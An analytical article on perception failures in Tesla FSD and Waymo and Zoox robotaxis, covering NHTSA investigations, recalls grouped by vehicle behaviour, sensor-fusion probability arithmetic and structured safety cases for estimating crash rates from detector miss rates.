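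NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency has reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that were impairing the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". NHTSA does not clearly say this of all nine crashes, and the fatal one involved a pedestrian, so a missed lead vehicle may not be the error in every case.

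Losing track of a vehicle and never detecting it are also different misperception patterns. If the software has tracked a car for several seconds before fog hides it, the planner could keep treating the car as present for a short time, which it can't do for a car the software never detected. Investigators may find it harder to tell these patterns apart in future. NHTSA has asked Tesla to recreate what the in-car display would have shown before each crash, but version 15 of FSD, which began rolling out in November 2026, replaces the display's drawings of detected objects with a generated video of the surroundings, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026).

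### Why the warnings came too late

A warning helps only if the software detects the problem, alerts the driver and leaves enough time for the driver to act. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks how long each stage takes. It also asks for training data, counts of false alarms, and the threshold for raising an alert. The questions suggest that the system uses a trained classifier to score how badly the conditions have degraded the images. Lowering the threshold would produce earlier warnings but more false ones, which drivers might learn to ignore.

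The same perception error can have different consequences depending on when the driver is alerted. In an invented example, a car is travelling at 65 mph (105 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle that its software has missed. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the alert comes six seconds before the car would hit the vehicle, the car stops with about 70 metres to spare. If it comes two seconds before, the car hits the vehicle at about 57 mph.

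Drivers can also overlook an alert or misunderstand it. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA has asked why. The agency believes the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to prevent a collision themselves.

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla has an interest in showing that its update works, so three is unlikely to be an underestimate. Nor does "may have affected" mean that the update would have prevented those crashes. Nine crashes are too few to estimate a success rate, especially as gaps in Tesla's crash labelling may have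 hidden others, but they are enough to show that this one update would not have dealt with the whole group.

Tesla has also promoted direct photon counting, which is meant to give the driving software the camera's raw light readings instead of a processed picture that can lose detail in very bright areas. According to NHTSA's summary closing its preliminary inquiry, Tesla said in April 2025 that this eliminates the degradation caused by glare. It could plausibly help with glare, but it should do much less in thick fog or dust, which scatter the light from a vehicle before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash.

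Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, with fines of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 answers, including the crash-by-crash data. Outsiders may never see much of the material. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were fully redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) shows that Tesla asked to keep one entire earlier response confidential.

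### The dispute over cameras alone

One of the delayed answers concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla gave to NHTSA during the preliminary inquiry. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras. Its contents are not public, and its title is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe* reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has pushed for self-driving cars that use only cameras, while competitors and many experts doubt that cameras alone are reliable enough in poor visibility. NHTSA's July letter quotes Musk's reply to a user who had posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions".

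Delray Beach shows that adding radar does not guarantee a better result. The Model 3 had radar, but Tesla's emergency braking required the radar and the camera to agree, and they never did. The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the software combines the two. Suppose a camera misses 10 per cent of stopped vehicles, radar misses 20 per cent, and the misses are independent. If both sensors must detect a vehicle before the car brakes, the chance of a miss is

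1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28

or 28 per cent, which is worse than either sensor alone. If one detection is enough, the chance is

0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

or 2 per cent. The price is more false alarms, because either sensor can then make the car brake for nothing. The 2 per cent would also be too optimistic if one cause, such as heavy rain, weakened both sensors at once.

Musk's claim about all conditions is hard to reconcile with the crashes NHTSA is investigating. A person who cannot see far through fog can slow down, and those crashes raise the question of whether FSD can tell when it needs to. Radar works in fog, dust and glare, so it could supply information when a camera is blinded. Restoring it might prevent many poor-visibility crashes, but a car with radar might still drive into a crossing truck, as both Florida cars did.

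### Repairs that depend on the cause

The likely effect of each remedy can be set against the conditions in which the crashes happened:

| Remedy | Crossing truck in clear weather | Sun glare | Fog or dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw camera readings | Uncertain | Could help | Little help |
| Radar that can trigger braking alone | Helps only if designed for crossing traffic | Could help | Could help |
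| Detecting degraded cameras | No help, as the weather was clear | Helps if early enough | Helps if early enough |
| Restricting where and when the system works | Would help | Helps if the system can recognise the glare | Helps if the system can recognise the conditions |
| Keeping the driver attentive | Would help | Helps unless glare also dazzles the driver | Helps less as the driver's own view shortens |

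Better sensors and image processing can prevent only perception errors with particular causes. An attentive driver can respond after an error and so help with many causes, including ones that engineers have not anticipated. This is why the NTSB's 2017 recommendations remained relevant when Tesla changed its cameras and software. Detecting degraded cameras falls between the two, because the software alerts the driver only to causes it can recognise.

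### The driver as part of the outcome

A supervising driver changes the probability of a crash after a perception error. If *r* is the chance that the driver steps in successfully, then

P(crash | error, situation) = (1 − *r*) × P(crash | error, situation, nobody steps in)

In a driverless car, *r* is zero. Engineers who want to apply crash rates from driver assistance to a robotaxi therefore need to know *r* under driver assistance, and that value varies with the cause of the error.

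The weather was clear in Delray Beach, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time. Judging from the truck's length and speed, its front end probably crossed the car's path about 2.6 seconds before impact. Even a driver who braked hard starting half a second later would have slowed the car to roughly 15 mph. In thick fog, the same driver might have seen the truck too late to do anything. But fog might also set off a degradation alert, whereas a software flaw in clear weather would not. Analysts therefore have to count both the warning and the driver's view as part of the situation for the transfer condition to hold.

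The driver's attention also depends on what manufacturers encourage. In an email to Tesla, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defect investigations, warned that a new function might encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD and rely on it too much. NHTSA's July letter lists 15 public statements about FSD for Tesla to justify. In one, Musk replied to a user who asked about texting while using FSD, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". According to the release notes for version 15, published in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), driver monitoring is less strict in the higher-speed driving profiles. Drivers may become less likely to catch a missed vehicle, even if the software misses fewer of them.

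Tesla's safety figure for FSD leaves out collisions that the supervising driver prevented. Over 12 months, Tesla counted one major collision per 6,006,200 miles with FSD on, against one per 660,164 miles for the average US driver. If drivers had prevented nine out of every ten collisions that would have happened without them, the same software without a driver would have had one per 600,000 miles or so, slightly worse than the average driver. The nine in ten is hypothetical, and Tesla has not published the information needed to replace it with a real number. Tesla says that version 15 improved the rate of "critical interventions" 25-fold, but has not defined the term or said what it compared the new version with.

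The question is already practical. Tesla began offering robotaxi rides without a supervisor in Austin on 22 January 2026, using the same FSD software, according to Electrek (2026). On 3 September it put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into service there, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster* (2026).

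Crashes in which the driver did nothing are the most useful for predicting what would happen in a driverless car. At Williston and Delray Beach, the cars hit the trailers at the speeds the software had maintained, so a driverless car with the same error and speed would have hit just as hard. Crashes in which the driver braked late would lead us to underestimate the force of a driverless car's impact.

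Late detection of a degraded camera could lead to the opposite mistake. A driverless car has nobody to alert, so the software has to slow the car, and it does not need 1.5 seconds to react. In the earlier example, if the car detected the problem two seconds before it would have hit the stopped vehicle and immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would hit at about 12 mph instead of 57. Tesla would have to program the car to brake hard when a camera is degraded, and accept needless stops when the software was wrong.

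## Robotaxi recalls that group failures by what the car did

Unlike Tesla, whose customers decide where and when to use FSD, a robotaxi company owns its cars and decides for all of them. After an incident, it can change the software or keep the whole fleet off a type of road within days. If it finds a safety defect, it must also file a recall with NHTSA. The cars do not go to a garage for such a recall, and the company has often finished the repair before it files.

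The recall form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, left it blank or entered "not reported" in their filings on poles, gates, school buses, floodwater, freeway construction zones and smoke, as Cruise had done after the San Francisco crash. They may still have known something about the cause. Zoox, for example, spent about two weeks investigating the root cause of its smoke incident and discussed it with NHTSA. Both companies defined their defects mainly by what the car did and chose how much explanation to add.

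| Filing | What the car did | Vehicles | Known incidents | Company's explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, June 2024 | Hit a pole | 672 | 1 collision | Low "damage score" for the pole, and no road edge on the map | New software and map |
| Waymo, May 2025 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | 16 collisions | How the car detected the barrier, or how it responded | New software |
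| Waymo, December 2025 | Stopped or slowed for school buses, then drove on too soon | 3,067 | 12 citations | Software concluded that the car was in another vehicle's way | New software |
| Waymo, May 2026 | Drove into floodwater on a faster road | 3,791 | 1 | Car slowed for the water but did not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive; software to follow |
| Waymo, June 2026 | Drove at speed in freeway construction zones | 3,871 | At least 13 | Car put other hazards first, failed to recognise the zone, or both | New software and operating changes |
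| Zoox, July 2026 | Drove into heavy smoke at a fire | 105 | 1 | Software may not detect heavy smoke | Avoiding fire scenes, then new software |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 | Car did not recognise the closure | No freeway driving; software to follow |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Moved off against a police officer's instruction | 4,488 | 1 collision | Software did not retain the instruction once traffic hid the officer | New software |

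### When one repair is enough

Waymo gave an unusually exact account of the pole defect. On 21 May 2024 one of its cars was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole, with nobody on board. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map had no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
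- The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Removing any one of the four would have prevented the collision. Waymo improved the software's response to poles and added the missing edges to the map, and every car had both changes by 6 June.

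The defect in the gates recall is harder to repair in this way because either of two problems can cause a collision, so a complete repair has to fix both. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, citing seven collisions with gates or chains, and Waymo later reported nine more. Nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed the collisions to how the car detected the barrier "or" how it responded to the detection. The filing does not break down the 16 collisions by cause. Waymo wrote that the software it released in November 2024 had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions, so some may still occur.

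NHTSA starts its investigations from the car's behaviour. In October 2025 it opened an inquiry into Waymo cars and school buses after a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street, stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo that December, defines the "subject behavior" as passing a bus that was preparing to load or unload, doing so, or finishing, or passing one whenever its stop arm was out. The definition does not mention sensors or software. NHTSA asked separately about the causes, the role of remote staff, and how the cars detect and classify stopped buses.

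An investigator has good reason to group incidents by what the car did before looking for their cause. If NHTSA had defined the incidents by a suspected cause, Waymo could have left out any with a different cause, including those nobody had yet explained.

### Perception failures and look-alikes

When a car does the wrong thing near a hazard, that is a perception failure if a correct description of the road would have prevented it. A car can also perceive the hazard correctly and still do the wrong thing.

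Zoox's smoke incident meets that test. On 20 June 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty Zoox car reached a fire scene that nobody had marked with cones. It drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it out in reverse. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the scene in Las Vegas. Zoox reported that its software might not detect heavy smoke, and the smoke also hid the fire scene behind it, so the car lacked information about both the smoke and the scene.

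Some of Waymo's freeway incidents also began with a perception failure. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix six times without recognising them, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The pole collision is a less obvious case, because the perception software detected the pole but underrated it, which had much the same effect as a misclassification.

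The flooded-road failure looks similar from outside but had a different cause. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might be unable to cross but continued at reduced speed. The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. The perception software had detected the hazard, but the car responded to it wrongly. A more exact depth estimate might still have helped, since Waymo described the water only as "potentially" impassable.

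The school-bus recall concerned a fault in reasoning that arose after a car had recognised the bus. Waymo had designed its cars not to block "priority vehicles", which include buses. Software released on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software in a car yielding to a stopped school bus could then determine that the car was in the way of the bus, or of another priority vehicle, and move it off to clear the path. The repair stopped the software from putting clearing the way above the duty to stay still.

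Another passing, in Austin on 12 January 2026, came from a person's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car. There was no collision.

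The worker's answer gave the driving software the same false information it would have had if the cameras had missed the flashing lights. An engineer could therefore use this incident to predict how the car behaves after it misreads a bus's signals, even though the error came from a person in another state. The repair would have to differ from the one for a camera error, such as better training or a clearer view for the remote worker, or a rule that the car stays put when its own sensors indicate that the signals may be on.

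The collision at an officer-controlled junction is the hardest to classify. According to Waymo's account, reported by the car-news site AutoSpies, an officer directed the car to stop on 8 May 2026 and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. While the officer was out of sight, the car's description of the road was incomplete, but a better camera could not have seen through the traffic. The car needed to remember the officer's signal, and Waymo found that its software did not fully retain an instruction once the person who gave it was out of view, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

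Other companies' cars have failed in comparable ways. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. Zoox recalled its software in May 2025 because a stopped car might move off after losing track of a person lying beside it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox described that defect as a risk only when the car was stationary or nearly so. In each case, the software stopped taking something into account because it was no longer being reported. An engineer who knew of the Zoox defect could reasonably have asked whether a Waymo car would do the same with an officer, though the people, vehicles and likely injuries were different.

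### The same behaviour with different risks

Waymo argued in its school-bus filing that the cars' sensors and collision avoidance were fully working when they passed the buses, and that no collisions had occurred. Whether those systems were working affects how dangerous each passing was. A car that misjudges its duty to wait can still detect a child stepping out and brake, but one that passes a bus because glare has blinded its cameras may detect neither the bus nor the child.

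The chance of harm when a car passes a bus is therefore an average over the causes:

P(harm | passes bus) = sum over causes of P(cause | passes bus) × P(harm | passes bus, cause)

A repair changes the mix of causes as well as the number of incidents. If Waymo fixes the cases in which the car could still see the children, fewer incidents will remain, but they could be more dangerous on average. Twelve citations without a collision are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a car with failing perception passed a bus.

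They are also a small sample. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports the Austin school district's allegation that one car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Working sensors make a collision less likely but do not rule it out. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

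The transfer condition requires the same perception error in the same situation. Two cars that pass a bus have behaved alike, but they may have had very different information. Grouping by behaviour matches incidents more loosely, and is better for finding a problem than for estimating the injuries it could cause. The cause would also have mattered in San Antonio, where fast-moving water could sweep away any car that drove into it, but a car that had not detected the water at all would probably have gone in faster.

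### Closed lanes after the June recall

Waymo tried several times to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes. After the Phoenix incidents in April 2026, it restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo said the software had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. It restricted freeway driving again and, on 8 June, decided to issue a recall.

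The June remedy covered both explanations. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and all the affected cars had the software by 29 June.

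AutoSpies reports that Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. The last three incidents came after Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November, according to Tiền Phong. Waymo added further limits on 10 and 11 November. The California Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and on 18 November Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide.

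At least one of the incidents that led to the ban seems to have had little to do with the June repair. According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, California's regulator cited three cars that had entered construction zones in Burlingame and another that had tried to get round a highway-patrol car during a "traffic break". Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold back traffic while workers clear debris or a crash ahead. Such a closure has no cones or signs and cannot be mapped in advance. As Waymo described it, the June update improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A police car weaving across an ordinary stretch of freeway would probably not have met that condition.

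The construction-zone entries are stronger evidence against the June remedy, because it was meant to prevent them. According to Tiền Phong's account of the November filing, the eight earlier entries happened because cars did not correctly recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. This suggests the June software had not fully solved the recognition problem, though Waymo's cars may have met many more closures by the autumn and handled most of them correctly. Without the number of closures they met, nobody outside the company can work out whether the failure rate had fallen.

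Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It called the two November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Engadget, and was still working on a lasting fix for closed lanes. The update for handling officers directing traffic had reached all the cars by 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

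### School buses after the November fix

Waymo began installing its school-bus repair on 5 November 2025 and finished on 17 November, three weeks before it filed the recall. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told KSAT that the updates had improved the cars' performance around school buses to "a level better than human drivers". But the Austin district had already reported that another Waymo car had passed a school bus after the repair. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* lists 20 such passings in Austin and six in Atlanta as of 5 December. According to Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Waymo tested its software with the district's buses in December, but Austin's count had reached 24 by mid-January.

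There were early signs that the fault Waymo had repaired was not the only one. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, fewer than half of the 26 passings the two districts had counted, though the comparison is rough because not every passing leads to a citation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) dates the Atlanta incidents from May 2025. The software Waymo blamed came out on 20 August, so any earlier passing must have had another cause.

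On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether a completed recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair, and it wants to find out what caused them. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* puts the number of vehicles at 2,895 and reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March 2026.

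A majority of incidents after the repair is weaker evidence that it failed than it seems, because the records cover a much longer period after the repair than before it. The first known incident that Waymo traced to the fault was on 22 September 2025, eight weeks before the repair was complete, whereas NHTSA had almost a year of incidents after it. Suppose a fleet passes ten stopped buses a month, six because of a software fault and four for other reasons. In the two months before a repair, it passes 20. If the repair removes the software fault, the fleet still passes 48 in the next 12 months, so about 70 per cent of the incidents come after the repair even though it worked as intended.

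That example also shows why Waymo and NHTSA could both be right. Waymo may have fixed the fault described in its filing, as its engineers believed, while the behaviour that worries schools and regulators continued. The remote worker's mistake in January could have happened even with perfect driving software. Waymo's cars have received no citations since March, which suggests that later changes helped, but cars can pass a bus without being cited, and the schools were closed for part of that time.

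### What restrictions can do before anyone knows the cause

Driving restrictions can work quickly because they do not depend on a diagnosis. On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving when and where faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. It decided on the recall four days later and was still developing the final software remedy when it filed. In May it restricted freeway driving "until the root causes could be identified". Zoox strengthened its measures for avoiding fire scenes while it finished its smoke update.

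A restriction, like the NTSB's advice to keep Autopilot to suitable roads, reduces the risk from every cause by lowering exposure, whereas a software repair lowers the chance of the error only for the causes it addresses.

Austin's school district asked for such a restriction in 2025, wanting Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when children were travelling to and from school. Topka asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during those hours or intended to, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall for that fix. The Austin car that followed the remote worker's wrong answer passed the bus at about 7:55 a.m., so the district's restriction would have prevented an incident that the software repair could not. It would also have stopped the service for more than eight hours a day, including the rush hours.

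For a restriction to work, Waymo has to predict where the problem will arise. It can do this for a scheduled road closure or a flood-prone underpass, but not for a traffic break or a fire that began five minutes ago. If the company draws the boundary too narrowly, as it seems to have done on 6 November, the behaviour continues. Drawing it widely enough to prevent the behaviour can mean keeping the cars off freeways altogether.

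Grouping by behaviour also lets a regulator deal with several companies together. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA's head told self-driving companies to address a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. A car that misses smoke and a car that forgets an officer's signal have different faults, but both can get in the way at an emergency. The demand applies to both companies without either having to share its software or admit to the other's fault.

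Grouping failures by behaviour misleads people when the company has repaired one cause and everyone else thinks the behaviour has gone. The December recall can be labelled "school buses", but Waymo described a much narrower failure, in which cars that had stopped or were stopping moved off because the software concluded they were in the way. Parents in Austin had no reason to make that distinction when cars kept passing buses.

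NHTSA does separate cases of the same behaviour by cause when it has the evidence. On 13 November 2026 it opened a separate inquiry into Honda and Acura engines that fail to restart after shutting off automatically at a stop. It already had an inquiry into the same failure in Hondas, but the vehicles in the new one "appear to have different root causes and respond differently to repairs". For school buses, this would mean counting separately the cars that did not recognise a bus's signals, those that recognised them but moved off too soon, and those that remote workers sent on by mistake. Waymo's December 2025 filing explained only the cars that had yielded and then moved off too soon.

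## A safety case that starts from the form of the error

Recalls deal with failures that cars have already had. Before a company deploys driverless cars, it has to argue that failures it has not yet seen will be rare enough to accept. It can't do that one cause at a time, because it doesn't know all the causes. It can instead start with the form of an error, such as a stopped car missing from the software's description of the road, work out what would follow, and consider the causes only to estimate how often the error happens.

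### Claims, arguments and evidence

An argument of this kind is called a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as that a car will stop for stationary vehicles on city streets. Evidence, such as a set of test results, establishes a fact. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, often by splitting a large claim into smaller ones that engineers can test. The case applies only to a stated context, so a case for dry summer streets does not cover the same car in snow.

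Safety cases come from industries such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power, where engineers build a system to a precise specification and can look for hazards part by part. Lee and colleagues argue that AI strains this approach, because developers train a system instead of specifying all its behaviour and only discover afterwards what it can do. They focus mainly on generative AI, but a perception network raises the same difficulty. Engineers can check a brake controller's code against a specification, but they cannot confirm that a network will detect every parked van by reading its millions of numerical settings. They have to test it on samples and reason from the results.

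### Who requires one

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must demonstrate that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human driver, and must monitor the system's performance on the road. The draft required manufacturers to submit a structured safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, and the adopted version takes the same approach.

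In March, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict tests with a pass mark (session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The manufacturer therefore chooses much of what to measure and has to justify its choices, and the authority has to judge that argument. Guidance on what counts as good evidence was still in draft in the spring, and the working party was due to receive it in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

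The forum voted twice, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. One vote added the rules to a 1958 agreement, whose members include the EU, the UK and Japan. Under that agreement, vehicles produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The second vote added the rules to a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition, for countries such as the US, Canada and China. The working party's secretary expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, considerably later than UN News had reported, which was within about a month.

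Some laws and voluntary standards are consistent with this approach. Under EU type-approval rules of 2022, authorities assess the manufacturer's safety concept for a fully automated vehicle and audit its safety management. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, centres on a safety case.

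### From a missed frame to a crash rate

A manufacturer working under rules like these still has to connect a test score with a claim about crashes. Salay and colleagues illustrate the gap with two sample claims from an earlier template for autonomous vehicles: that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images that contain them. The template has no method for calculating how the crash rate would change if the detector reached 90 per cent.

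Their Integration Safety Case for Perception is a template for the missing part of the argument. Its basic unit is the *hazardous misperception pattern*, which has two parts:

- a driving situation in which a particular behaviour by the car would end in a crash
- all the sequences of perception errors that would make the car behave that way in that situation.

In the left-turn example, the situation includes an oncoming vehicle too close to stop, and the error sequences are those that would make the road look clear for long enough to start the turn. The situation covers only the road and the movement of vehicles, and the errors are defined only by their form.

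For each pattern, engineers set upper limits on the three factors introduced earlier and multiply the limits. The factors are the *crash rate* (how often a crash follows the error pattern in a given situation), the *misperception rate* (how often the pattern occurs in that situation) and the exposure. They must also show that a perception error in that situation can cause a crash only if the pattern occurs, since otherwise the product would leave out some crashes. They then add up the results for all the patterns and make an allowance for situations they have overlooked, which they might base on human crash statistics.

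Weather, lighting and the type of object do not appear in the crash rate or the exposure. Salay and colleagues call them *perception-only conditions*, because they make errors more or less likely without affecting how the car moves. They enter through the misperception rate. With S for the situation and E for the error pattern,

P(E | S) = sum over conditions of P(E | S, condition) × P(condition | S)

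Engineers measure how often the detector produces the pattern in each condition and weight each result by how common the condition is. The weights can come from outside sources, such as weather records for visibility or vehicle sales for colours and shapes. If engineers retrain the detector, they need to repeat only the detector tests. The analysis of braking distances and traffic stays the same, which addresses part of Lee and colleagues' concern about systems that keep changing.

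### Fourteen missed frames

Salay and colleagues worked through one pattern in full, a stopped car ahead. Their car has a top speed of 40 km/h and drives on clear summer days in a small city. A detector called PointPillars looks for objects in the lidar data ten times a second, producing a set of results called a *frame* each time. The car should brake gently, at 2.01 metres per second squared, and come to rest 4 metres behind the stopped car. If the software stops reporting the stopped car, the planner may release the brakes and speed up. The car can brake at no more than 2.86 metres per second squared, so it can still stop in time only if the interruption is short.

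Researchers combined the physics of braking with simulation to find the shortest interruption in braking that could lead to a crash. It lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames at ten frames a second, and begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car, with the self-driving car accelerating as hard as it can throughout. However, the software's tracker keeps an object in the description of the road until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. The detector therefore has to miss the stopped car in at least 9 + 5 = 14 frames. A gentle stop from 40 km/h takes about 5.5 seconds, so the approach contains at most 55 frames.

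If the detector misses the car in each frame with probability *p*, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of the pattern is

P(14 or more misses in 55) = sum from k = 14 to 55 of C(55, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(55 − k)

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 55 frames are misses. To find *p*, Salay and colleagues ran the detector on frames from a public dataset in which there was a car ahead. They treated crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, as a separate condition, and added a margin for sampling error at 99 per cent confidence.

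| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper limit on the miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Chance of 14 or more misses | 1.15 in 100,000 | 206 in 100,000 |
| Upper limit on the share of such scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the misperception rate | 1.12 in 100,000 | 8.86 in 100,000 |

The contributions add up to 9.98 in 100,000, or roughly one approach in 10,000. For the crash rate, Salay and colleagues assumed that every occurrence of the pattern ends in a crash. For exposure, they assumed a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so 1.11 / 500 = 0.0022 of all frames mark the end of such an approach. The final limit is

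1 × 0.0000998 × 0.0022 = 0.00000022

or 2.2 in 10 million.

That number is easy to misread because it applies to a *state*, a snapshot of the car and its surroundings taken ten times a second. If one approach in 10,000 ended in a crash, with an approach every 500 metres, the car would crash once every 5,000 km. By Tesla's figure, the average US driver goes about 200 times as far between crashes, though that figure counts only major collisions. A safety case with this limit in it would not yet support putting the car on the road. The detector may be safer than the comparison suggests, because the estimate is an upper limit and several of its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic.

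Crowded scenes account for almost nine tenths of the limit, yet the detector did slightly better in them than elsewhere. Their limit is higher only because it is based on just 67 frames. The detector missed the car in three of them. If the true miss rate were the measured 0.045, the chance of 14 misses in a crowded scene would be about 1 in 10 million instead of 2 in 1,000. The limit could also be too low, because the usual formula for the margin is unreliable with so few misses. An exact calculation from three misses in 67 frames puts the upper limit near 0.15, which would make the final figure about 16 times higher. Testing a few thousand more crowded frames would probably change the result more than a modest improvement to the detector.

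### The same misses with a different cause

The calculation treats misses as independent from frame to frame. That may be reasonable for ordinary cars, which a detector might miss now and then because of small variations in the lidar data. Salay and colleagues point out that it does not hold for unusual cars, because a detector that fails to recognise an odd-looking vehicle in one frame is likely to fail in the next. They left that case for later work, but a simple estimate is possible. Suppose the detector either detects a car in every frame or misses it in every frame, and the average miss rate is still 0.067. The chance of 14 or more misses is then the chance that the detector always misses that car, which is 0.067, or one approach in 15. This is about 5,800 times the 1.15 in 100,000 calculated for independent misses.

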